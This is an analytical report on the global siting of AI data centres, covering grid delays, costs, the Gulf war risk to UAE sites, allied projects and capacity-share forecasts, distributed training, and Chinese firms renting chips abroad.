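Building many data centres in one place can also lengthen the wait for a grid connection. Frankfurt's existing data centres have used up much of the local grid's spare capacity, and some developers are reportedly moving to Belgium.

Governments can shorten these waits. In the UAE, officials tell state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. Democracies could more easily copy Texas, which connects new power plants first and reduces their output when lines are full. Most other grid operators make a new plant wait until they have strengthened the network enough for the busiest hours of the year. The Texas method shortens the wait to two to three years, compared with the five to seven typical elsewhere in the country. A similar approach works for data centres. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could connect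 another 110 GW of data centres if these sites drew less from the grid 1% of the time, for example by switching to batteries.

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection install behind-the-meter power, usually gas turbines or engines. Abilene used turbines for some of its early phases, and xAI ran its Colossus site in Tennessee on about 460 MW of them. On-site power can save a year or more, but it costs more per kilowatt-hour than the grid in most places, and a site needs spare generators or batteries in case a generator fails. It also produces local pollution and carbon dioxide. Equipment is scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out of turbines through 2028, and large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive. Fuel cells arrive within three to four months but are much more expensive. Most operators therefore use on-site power only until the grid connection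 is ready.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that without on-site power, American timelines would look more like Germany's, but their own estimates suggest a smaller effect. An American site that waits for the grid takes 30 months, a year less than the German average, even though that average includes sites with their own generators.

### Energy and capital as rival explanations

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give energy a larger role in siting decisions. They used language-model tools to search company reports, policy documents and news from 2015 to 2025 for the reasons companies chose their sites. They found that new AI sites cluster where renewable energy is plentiful, the grid is mature, the climate is cool and policy is stable. They also found that Google and Meta prioritise renewable energy, while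 Microsoft and Oracle prioritise regulation and tax incentives.

This method records only published reasons, and companies are more likely to publicise a wind farm than a lenient permit office. Much of the material also predates the rush for AI capacity. Still, the two accounts overlap, because a region with spare electricity can usually connect a new site sooner. Chen and colleagues compare the electricity that data centres will need in 2030 with each region's power supply. The ratio approaches 0.5 in Ireland and exceeds 0.25 in Oregon, but stays below 0.10 in Texas, Australia and Japan. A low ratio does not guarantee a quick connection, since developers in the Tokyo region wait more than five years.

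Energy prices can also matter more than delays in particular countries. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American. If doubling the price costs a site $441 million, tripling it costs about $880 million. British sites take ten months longer than American ones, which costs about $450 million at the model's rate. A British minister who wants more data centres therefore has at least as much reason to worry about power prices as about permits. German sites take 18 months longer than American ones, and that delay alone costs $877 million.

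Capital plays little part in the model, which assumes a hyperscaler that pays with its own cash. Brookings notes that several frontier developers depend on outside investors, and that Gulf governments have used their sovereign wealth to take stakes in AI infrastructure. A rich host government such as Abu Dhabi's may therefore attract a project partly by funding it, even if another country could build it faster. Delay does more harm to companies that borrow, however. A company whose capital costs 12% a year would lose 10.7% of a site's value by opening a year late, about twice the share a hyperscaler would lose, and its lenders might withdraw in the meantime.

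### War in the Gulf

Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres on 1 March 2026, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Amazon does not appear to have published what the attacks cost. Iran's military later threatened OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site.

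The UAE's first place in the ranking takes no account of the war, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two versions of it.

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of the site's cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

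In the long war, the UAE drops to sixth place and its sites lose about 11 percentage points against American ones. About half of that loss comes from a year's delay and the rest from insurance and construction, so in this case political risk costs about as much as lost time.

The insurance assumptions also look low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million after the fighting began, which is 5% of the insured value rather than the assumed 1%. Their figures for land imply that a 100 MW site costs around $6 billion, so full cover at that rate would cost about $300 million a year, several times the electricity bill. The rate may have been a brief peak, and an owner could insure only part of the site. But insurers were also limiting how much cover they sold, and the head of the American power company Constellation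 Energy asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

Owners could protect a site with reinforced walls, underground halls, jamming or air defences. Brookings doubts that these would reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drones, which could also hit the power supply. Governments and companies have gone ahead anyway. Washington eased exports to the UAE four months after the strikes and agreed a large chip deal with Qatar in November. Either they consider another attack unlikely, or they think early capacity is worth the risk. The governments also have diplomatic reasons to go ahead, which a model of a data centre's profits would not include.

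### Opposition in the United States

Data centres are unpopular with American voters, who worry about electricity bills, water, land and losing jobs to AI. Legislators have proposed bills to stop new construction even in Virginia, long a centre of the industry, and in Georgia and Oklahoma, where developers used to face few rules. Some governors have turned to taxing the energy that data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider unlikely to take effect.

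So far developers have coped by moving to places that allow construction. The American time to power of 24 months is for states such as Texas, where companies are building, not California. It is also counted only from when a project has its permits, so a county that refuses permission doesn't lengthen it. The model could therefore keep showing the United States as fast even as fewer places allow construction.

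The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections increased this risk. *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026), from the trade site Compute Forecast (not the Europe 2031 paper of the same name), argues that state governments, utility commissions and local communities now pose a greater risk to developers than Washington does. It estimates that 46–70 GW of planned capacity in seven states could be delayed beyond 2030 or never built. That is 1.5 to 2.3 times the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026, although companies would never have finished many of the sites they announce anyway. Projects already under construction are much safer, so most of the effect would come towards the end of the decade.

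More than half of the capacity at risk is in Texas. That may only reflect how much companies plan to build there. But Texas is also where developers go when other states refuse them, and its grid is one of the quickest in the country to connect to. A developer shut out of Virginia can move to Texas and lose little time. If Texas became as slow as Virginia, the next best site might well be in Finland or Canada.

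## What each allied region is building, and whether the American share will fall

The five largest known AI data centres are all in the United States, and their computing equipment can together draw 4.4 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. *Europe 2031* projects that the whole of Europe will have about 2 GW by the end of 2026. Allied countries have announced many times that amount. The American share of world capacity will fall only if they build much of what they have announced, and do so faster than American companies add capacity at home.

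Announcements are a poor guide to how much capacity will be built. A developer usually quotes the size of the finished campus, even when it has money and power for only the first building. Some figures count only the power drawn by the computing equipment, while Epoch estimates that a whole site draws 20–50% more. It therefore helps to count running capacity, capacity under construction and planned capacity separately.

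### OpenAI's projects in Abu Dhabi and Britain

Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres, includes the Abilene site. In late 2026 its Abu Dhabi project was still under construction and its British project was on hold.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1 GW cluster, with the first 200 MW to be running in 2026. Khazna, G42's data centre company, is building it. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, said that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 and that more than 5,000 people were working on the site (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). Seven weeks after that quarter ended, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction, though the first building could already have been running. Epoch projects that the full 1 GW of equipment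 will be in place in the first quarter of 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion.

OpenAI may not be the customer by then. According to ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times story, OpenAI paused its plans to lease a huge data centre in the UAE after similar sites suffered damage. Epoch names OpenAI as the user but thinks G42 will probably own the chips, so G42 could finish the site and rent it to someone else. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gives 2030 as the planned date for the other 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus and marks that project "uncertain".

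Stargate UAE also shows how quickly a fixed amount of capacity shrinks as a share of the world's total. Epoch AI expects the site to hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, which would have been a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Epoch also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at that rate too, it will reach about 150 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, and the site will hold a little over 1% of it.

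Britain's Stargate was much smaller from the start. OpenAI planned up to 8,000 chips by the end of March 2026 and 31,000 eventually, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Stargate Pause Puts 5,000 UK Jobs, AI Growth Plans at Risk*. If the chips were similar to the GB300s that G42 is buying, 31,000 would need about 90 MW. OpenAI's partner was Nscale, a London neocloud. On 9 April OpenAI paused the project and said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Bloomberg also linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to limit spending before a stock market listing.

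The Stargate UK plan may never have been very firm. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently announced the project without visiting one of its main sites. An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was supposed to go.

Nscale lost a second large customer in October, when Microsoft left another of the company's British projects because of electricity delays (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) suggests that the loss could disrupt the company's planned stock market listing. Nscale is also one of the five companies behind the Nordic-Baltic bid for an EU gigafactory, so its trouble in Britain could affect that project too.

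### Nvidia's 2 GW in Australia

On 9 September 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that eight Australian partners would deliver "up to" 2 GW of "land, power and shell capacity" by 2027. This means sites and buildings with electricity that can hold chips. The chips may not all be installed by then, so running AI capacity could be lower.

Much of the programme is also older than the announcement. The partners were already building, and Nvidia has now given their projects a common name and target, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia signs eight Australian data centre partners*. CDC, one of the eight, has 800 MW under construction in Australia and New Zealand. IREN is developing an 800 MW campus at Bundey in South Australia. Firmus had started work on 150 MW in Melbourne and Tasmania by October 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Nvidia Partners in $2.9 Billion Australia Data Center Drive*. These projects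 total 1.75 GW, but some of CDC's sites are for ordinary data centre work. Nvidia hasn't said which sites it counts or where the electricity will come from.

Australia had about 1.6 GW of data centres of all kinds in September, according to an industry lobby cited by fnnews (2026). Very little of that seems to have been in large AI clusters. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. Firmus had expected to open its first sites by April, so they were either late, too small to count as major, or not publicly known. The company has talked of reaching 1.6 GW by 2028, more than ten times the capacity of its first phase.

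### Continental Europe, Norway and the countries with mostly plans

Europe's running capacity is small by any count, and most of it is in the Nordic countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. That site's equipment now draws just over 1 GW. Europe 2031's estimate for the continent is higher, at 2 GW, probably because its database includes sites as small as 10 MW.

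In the same database, Europe is projected to reach almost 21 GW by 2031. France would have 37% of that, or nearly 8 GW, and Norway and Germany about 1.9 GW each. The largest projects are gigawatt-scale sites in France and Portugal, followed by sites of more than 500 MW in the Netherlands, Romania, Norway, Germany, Italy and Britain. The EU's gigafactories hardly affect the total, since their minimum of 930 MW is less than 5% of it. EuroHPC JU hasn't chosen a site for them yet.

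For four countries, Europe 2031 lists only the capacity that developers have announced: 3.6 GW in Canada, 5 GW in India, 4 GW in South Korea and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. Canada seems the most likely of the four to build on time, since it ranks just behind the UAE, the United States and Finland in the Carnegie model. South Korean sites take an average of 40 months from approval to first running chips, so a project approved in December 2026 would open around April 2030. In India, OpenAI is starting with 100 MW, which is 2% of the country's announced total.

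Japan has no gigawatt-scale project on the list, only plans for several sites of a few hundred megawatts each. It is also slipping as a location for cloud computing in general. Tokyo was among the world's 20 largest hyperscale data centre markets in early 2025 but had dropped out a year later, according to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets*.

| Project | Owner or developer, and main customer | Size | Stage in late 2026 |
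|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's existing sites, Australia and New Zealand | CDC, for many kinds of customer | More than 550 MW | Running |
| CDC's new sites, Australia and New Zealand | CDC | 800 MW | Under construction |
| Stargate UAE | G42, for OpenAI | 1 GW | Under construction; OpenAI has reportedly paused a lease |
| Project Southgate, Australia | Firmus | 150 MW, perhaps 1.6 GW by 2028 | First phase due in April 2026 |
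| Bundey, Australia | IREN | 800 MW | In development |
| EU gigafactories | Seven consortia, for public and private users | At least 930 MW | Bidding |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | G42 | 4 GW | Announced for 2030 |
| Stargate UK | Nscale, for OpenAI | Up to 31,000 chips | Paused in April |
| Nscale's other British project | Nscale, for Microsoft | Not stated | Microsoft left in October |

### How Europe 2031 builds its forecast

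Europe 2031 first estimates how much AI capacity the world will have and then divides it among regions. It puts world capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted 435 GW by 2030 in a study for its *AI 2027* scenario. Europe 2031 assumes slower growth because chip factories can't expand fast enough. It forecasts that annual growth will slow from about 2.2-fold at present to 1.25-fold by 2031, when capacity reaches 373 GW.

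It checks this total against the supply of EUV lithography machines. About 700 of them should exist by 2031. If all of them made only AI chips, they could produce 780–870 GW of capacity from 2026 onwards. Half that, 390–430 GW, would still be enough to meet the forecast.

The regional shares come from three different methods:

1. For Europe, it adds up existing and announced AI data centres and assumes that developers will mostly build them.
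2. For countries other than the United States and China, it starts from announcements. Those in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 GW, and it assumes that this group's share will reach about 11%.
3. For China, it takes today's 11.5% from Epoch's data on who owns chips and follows the AI Futures Project in assuming a rise to 15%.

The American share, just under 70%, is what remains after subtracting the other regions' shares from the total. It doesn't come from a count of American projects, so an error in any other region's share changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

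### Fourteen times the capacity and almost the same share

A region's share is its capacity divided by the world's. For Europe,

$$\frac{1.5\ \text{GW}}{30\ \text{GW}} = 5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{21\ \text{GW}}{373\ \text{GW}} \approx 5.6\%$$

Europe's capacity would grow 14-fold between the start of 2026 and 2031, with new buildings in France, Norway and Portugal. The world's capacity would grow more than 12-fold over the same period, so Europe's share would rise by only about half a percentage point.

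In general, if a region's capacity grows by a factor $g_r$ in a year and the world's by $g_w$, the region's share changes from $s$ to

$$s' = s \times \frac{g_r}{g_w}$$

If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, a country that doubles its own each year will still lose a fifth of its share annually. A country that starts with 5% would have 2.6% after three years.

Europe's share is probably falling at the moment. If the world's capacity grew 2.2-fold in 2026, it would end the year at 66 GW, and Europe's 2 GW would be 3% of that. Data on individual sites suggests a lower world total. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its dataset covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September, and the 99 sites it now includes can draw 20.4 GW. If the coverage is still about the same, the world has roughly 46 GW, and Europe has a little over 4% of it. The sites added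 since September may have raised the coverage, which would lower the estimated world total and bring Europe's share closer to 5%.

Europe 2031 nevertheless expects Europe's share to reach 8% in 2028 before it falls again. That peak is hard to believe. At the forecast's own pace, the world would have around 125 GW at the start of 2028, and 8% of that is 10 GW. Europe would have to add 8 GW in 2027, four times as much as it had built in all previous years. If the peak came at the end of 2028, Europe would have another year to build, but the world total would also be much larger. Since most European countries need at least two years to get a site running, the capacity for 2028 would already need to be under construction. The peak seems more likely to come later and be lower, if it comes at all.

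### Where the forecast could be wrong

The most obvious risk is that developers won't build what they announce. Europe 2031 acknowledges this and expects unannounced plans to partly make up for it. But Britain lost two projects with well-known customers in seven months. If Europe built only half of the 19 GW it is due to add after 2026, and the chips went elsewhere, its share in 2031 would be about 3%.

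An earlier draft of Europe 2031 put Europe at 2.3 GW for the end of 2026 and slightly below 5% in 2031. The published version has 2 GW and slightly above 5%. Both changes would be expected if developers finish projects late and keep announcing new ones. Federal Reserve staff also had trouble with dates when they charted planned AI clusters. They counted undated projects below a certain size in the 2030 total, and they left out China's plans for lack of information.

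The 11% share for other countries comes to 41 GW in 2031, but the announcements on the list add up to 24 GW, or about 6% of the world total. Smaller sites in Japan, Australia and Malaysia could supply part of the missing 17 GW, and companies still have time to announce more. But the largest item on the list, the UAE's 5 GW, consists mostly of a phase that Epoch calls uncertain. Some of the capacity would also be outside allied regions. The two foreign sites that Epoch's overview singles out are in Malaysia.

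China's 15% may well be too high. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. China's share is larger in gigawatts, and Huawei isn't the only Chinese supplier. Even so, China would have to import many more chips or greatly improve domestic production to raise its share. If China stayed at 11.5%, the method would give the other 3.5 points to the United States.

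The forecast also counts chips inconsistently, because China's share covers chips that Chinese companies own, while Europe's covers chips in European data centres. A Chinese-owned cluster in Malaysia would be counted under both China and other countries, which would make the American share, calculated as the remainder, too small.

The largest risk to the American share is probably state and local opposition to new capacity. Under the forecast, the United States has about 255 GW in 2031. If opposition blocked all of the 46–70 GW that the trade site Compute Forecast considers at risk, and none of it were built elsewhere, the American share would be 61–64%. If the chips went to other countries instead, the share would be 50–56%. These are worst cases, because developers could move some of the projects to states with less opposition.

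Days after the November midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centres, which it now calls "compute campuses" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*). The company was also discussing whether to revise the capacity it expects for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

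### If Europe aimed for 15%

At the 15% share that Europe 2031 favors, Europe would have 56 GW in 2031, 35 GW more than in the default forecast. Large sites take years to build, so most of the added capacity would open in 2030 or 2031, even if Europe had decided to build it in 2026. Likely locations include the Nordic countries for their hydropower, France for its nuclear power, Spain and Portugal for their solar power, and old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that still have gigawatt-scale grid connections.

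| | Default forecast, 2031 | Europe at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% (255 GW) | about 59% (221 GW) |
| China | 15% (56 GW) | about 13.5% (50 GW) |
| Europe | 5.6% (21 GW) | 15% (56 GW) |
| Other countries | 11% (41 GW) | slightly under 11% |

The world total is the same in both columns because, according to Europe 2031, the supply chain already makes AI chips at close to its maximum rate. If a French data centre buys 100,000 of them, other buyers, in Texas or Abu Dhabi for example, have to wait. Europe 2031 estimates that the American share would fall by 9 percentage points and China's by 1.5, which together is slightly more than Europe gains, presumably because of rounding.

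The argument is weaker when chips are easy to get. If servers are unsold because buyers have nowhere to plug them in, a Norwegian site with power adds to the world's running capacity without taking servers from a site in Texas. The market was arguably moving that way in late November 2026, when rental prices fell and some servers went unsold. Europe 2031 concedes in a footnote that faster European sites could bring capacity online sooner, but calls it uncertain whether European sites would be faster.

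Money is another obstacle. At the cost per gigawatt that Epoch estimates for Stargate UAE, an extra 35 GW would cost roughly $1.3 trillion. That is more than global spending on data centres in 2026, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at almost $1 trillion. European governments can't pay for this, and Europe 2031 expects part of the money to come from American AI companies that choose to build in Europe. The American share of hosting would then fall by more than the American share of ownership.

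American capacity would still grow about tenfold in the 15% scenario. The United States could lose this much share even during the fastest construction boom in its history.

### Other forecasts, and what to watch

According to Europe 2031's draft, the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that all Western AI capacity will be in the United States. With China at 15%, this would leave 85% for the United States, compared with 68% in Europe 2031. The assumption can't be literally true, since Europe already has data centres, but it would make sense if frontier developers want their chips together and build wherever they can get power soonest.

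Synergy Research Group, now part of TechInsights, is a more independent source. It tracks the data centres of 21 large cloud and internet companies, whether or not those data centres do AI work. In early 2026, 15 of the 20 largest markets were in the United States, up from 13 two years earlier, and only one was in Europe. Hyperscale capacity grew 71% in Texas over the past year and 36% worldwide. Sydney and Tokyo left the top 20, and Dublin and Amsterdam fell in the rankings because of local constraints. These figures describe recent years and do not forecast AI capacity, but they show no sign of a shift towards the allies.

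Epoch's customs data point the same way. The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 but 78% of the new capacity in the first half of 2026. A country's share of the total rises as long as its share of new capacity is higher than its share of what already exists. If $S$ is the American share of the stock, $n$ its share of the year's additions and $g$ the factor by which the world's stock grows, the share a year later is

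$$S' = \frac{S + (g-1)\,n}{g}$$

If the American share of the stock ($S$) is 72%, the stock grows by a factor ($g$) of 2.2 in a year, and the American share of new capacity ($n$) is 78%, the American share of the stock would rise to about 75%. If $n$ were 60%, it would fall to about 65%. Because the stock more than doubles every year, one year of different choices about where to add capacity can substantially reduce a lead that took several years to build.

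For its share of total capacity to reach 68% by 2031, the United States would have to receive about 68% of all the capacity added from 2026 onwards, ten points less than it received in early 2026. If it received less than 72% of a full year's imports and domestic production, its share of the total would have begun to fall. One quarter's figure wouldn't be enough to show this, since a few large deliveries can distort it.

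Power connected at foreign sites would show the change somewhat later than chip deliveries, but it is harder to misread. Stargate UAE should have at least 200 MW running by early 2027 and 1 GW by early 2028. Europe should pass 10 GW during 2028 if its share is going to reach 8%. Australia's 2 GW will count only when the operators can say how many chips are running in the buildings.

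## Whether hosting computing capacity brings frontier capability

Even if Europe reaches 15% of the world's AI capacity, it may still have no company that can build a model as good as OpenAI's. Many people who want more capacity at home assume that it would bring frontier capability, meaning the ability to develop such models as well as use them. Researchers want to work where chips are plentiful. Universities and start-ups with access to a nearby cluster can run experiments they couldn't otherwise afford, and what they learn helps with the next model. A host government can also require priority access for its own developers in return for a permit or subsidy, which matters most when chips are scarce.

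The opposing claim is that capability stays with whoever uses the chips. A finished data centre employs technicians and guards, while the people who design the models log in from elsewhere. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they have access to much more computing there. But that access comes with a job at an American company, and moving to Abilene without one would not give a researcher use of the chips there. Britain hosts little AI capacity but has frontier researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which has its headquarters in London. Google, an American company, owns what they make.

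### How much capacity frontier developers use

Epoch AI has estimated the capacity that five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
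| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the estimates start from figures such as electric power and spending, and that some of the assumptions are guesswork. OpenAI has published its total power, which makes its chip use easier to estimate. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how their parent companies divide up their chips. OpenAI's estimated lead over DeepMind could easily be an error, but Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI.

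If the world stock was 15 million H100-equivalents, Europe's share of roughly 5% would have been 750,000. That is less than half of what OpenAI alone used and well below the bottom of OpenAI's range. With a world stock of 20 million, Europe would have had 1 million, still below that range. Europe's chips also serve thousands of unrelated customers, while OpenAI can move its chips between projects.

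OpenAI devoted half of its computing, some 870,000 H100-equivalents, to research and training. Epoch had earlier found that in 2024, when research and training took a larger share, most of that computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government that budgets for one big training run will therefore underestimate what a frontier developer needs. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train. Germany's JUPITER has the equivalent of 24,000 H100s, which are faster than the chips OpenAI had then, so Europe could repeat that run on a machine it already owns. But OpenAI's computing power has grown about 17-fold since the end of 2023.

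### Where developers train their models

Companies seldom reveal which site trained which model, but most frontier training in 2026 almost certainly takes place in the United States, which has the five largest known AI data centres. OpenAI uses a site in Abilene, Texas, Anthropic uses Amazon's site in Indiana, and SpaceXAI uses its Colossus sites in Tennessee.

Training doesn't have to happen near users, so developers care much more about a site's size than about its distance from users. CSIS cites forecasts that a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030. At the power per chip implied by the Emirati chip allowance, a million GB300s would need almost 3 GW. Outside the United States, only Abu Dhabi has a firm site for anything close to that, if G42 builds the whole campus.

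A large cluster also needs experienced staff. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers had to find the faulty part, replace it and restart from the last saved copy of the model. A new site in Portugal could hire or bring in experienced engineers, but a company that already runs several American clusters has them nearby. Frontier developers also have to protect their models' weights from theft, which is one of the main arguments for American sites.

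### Training one model at several sites

If one site is too small, a developer can divide a training run between several. The usual method gives each site a complete copy of the model and repeats three steps:

1. Each site processes different data and calculates how to adjust every number in the model.
2. The sites send one another their adjustments.
3. Each site applies the average, so that all the copies stay the same.

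The amount of data in the second step is large. For a model with $P$ parameters, or weights, $b$ bytes for each adjustment and a link that carries $B$ bits a second, two sites need

$$t = \frac{8bP}{B}$$

seconds to exchange them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, every exchange would be about 45 trillion bits in each direction. Suppose the calculation in each step takes 20 seconds and the chips sit idle during the exchange.

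| Link between two sites | How often they exchange | Waiting per step | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabits a second | Every step | 4.5 seconds | 18% |
| 0.4 terabits a second | Every step | 112 seconds | 85% |
| 0.4 terabits a second | Every 100 steps | 1.1 seconds | 5% |

Developers can improve on this by sending some adjustments while the chips are still calculating others. Distance within Europe adds only milliseconds, so a developer mainly needs a lot of dedicated fibre. Google has trained Gemini models across several of its own data centres since 2023, and Microsoft linked its AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia in 2025.

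The last row of the table depends on a newer method. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging data with the others. In its tests, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual with little or no loss of quality, but the models were tiny. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents, but Kimi K3 is 280 times as large. The sites' copies of the model also drift apart between exchanges, and this drift tends to get worse with more sites or longer gaps.

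Some training, such as reinforcement learning, is easier to spread across distant sites. The model attempts many problems, and the developer trains it on the attempts that worked. Distant sites can produce the attempts, much as they would answer users, and only the scored results and the updated model have to cross the network. So sites in Finland and France could contribute to the same model without a very fast link between them. Both would need a copy of the weights, though, so a thief could target the less secure one.

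Several allied sites could therefore technically operate as one, but coordinating them would be hard. The seven planned EU gigafactories will belong to different consortia, which may choose different chips and will have their own customers. Someone would have to reserve most of the chips at all seven for the same months. Even then, the seven sites at their minimum sizes would total 600,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI had in the spring of 2025, and they won't open until 2028.

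### Developers in allied countries

Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is the best-known European developer. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak computing rate as H100s. In June 2025 it announced a cluster of 18,000 newer Nvidia chips in Essonne, south of Paris. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal 45,000 H100s, or 2.6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

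Mistral could rent chips in the United States, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so a lack of European data centres isn't what holds it back. But it has far less to spend than OpenAI, which has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. Mistral's largest funding round by the end of 2025 raised €1.7 billion. A European cluster would help Mistral close that gap only if Mistral could use it for much less than the market price.

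In December 2024 the Canadian government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto developer of AI models for businesses, for computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre that CoreWeave, an American company, was to run. Cohere gained capacity because the government paid for it, and the same money might have bought as much or more in another country.

SoftBank, Japan's largest AI investor, has put much of its money into OpenAI, an American developer. It has invested far less in its own chips and models, though it had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips in Japan by mid-2025 and one of its subsidiaries trains Japanese-language models. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company with founders from Google, has worked on methods that need less computing, such as combining existing models.

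South Korea will be a better test, because it has several developers and plans to give them a lot of chips. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, which was due to receive 60,000. Together these could amount to over 600,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025, though spread over several owners and years. The government also runs a competition to develop Korean models and lends chips to the teams. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver after a dispute over the company's use of a component from Alibaba's Qwen model, a problem that more chips alone would not have solved.

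The UAE had its greatest success as a model developer before it had much computing capacity. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 40B in 2023, which for a while led a popular ranking of open models. The Institute trained the larger Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented through Amazon's cloud. In 2025 an Emirati university and G42 released K2 Think, which they built on one of Alibaba's models.

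None of these developers had a frontier model in December 2026. Allied companies that publish their models' weights trail both Chinese and American developers. Epoch says it would like to cover developers that compete globally with fewer resources, such as the leading Chinese laboratories.

Allied developers have few chips and weaker models, which fits the claim that computing capacity brings capability, but fits equally well with the idea that they have few chips because they have little revenue. The Chinese companies are more informative because they have relied on chips outside China.

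### Chinese models on chips in Southeast Asia

For years, American export controls covered shipments of chips but mostly did not restrict renting access to them. A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* describes the practice as "train abroad, run inference at home". Renting was still illegal if the customer was on an American blacklist or used a shell company to hide its identity.

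On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. He also accused the company of large-scale "distillation", meaning that it trained a model on the answers of a leading Anthropic model. The Chinese foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and international cooperation. By August the Commerce Department was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

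In an October 2026 report on Chinese computing capacity, IFP estimated how much these rentals matter. Its projection for 2027 assumes that earlier trends would have continued without a new rule. The figures appear in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) and 정's *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (2026).

| H100-equivalents available to Chinese companies | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
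|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| All sources | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

Rented chips were about 24% of the total in 2026, and smuggled chips were another 22%. Rentals would have supplied more than two-fifths of the growth in 2027. Chinese companies were renting 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, about as much as all of Europe hosted at the start of the year.

The total is less certain than the table suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives about 2.8 million by adding up the work Chinese companies do, and 2.7 million from a colleague's chip count, which includes an allowance for Western clouds. Its author acknowledges that the first method involves more guessing. Timing may explain part of the difference from IFP's figure, because capacity grows quickly.

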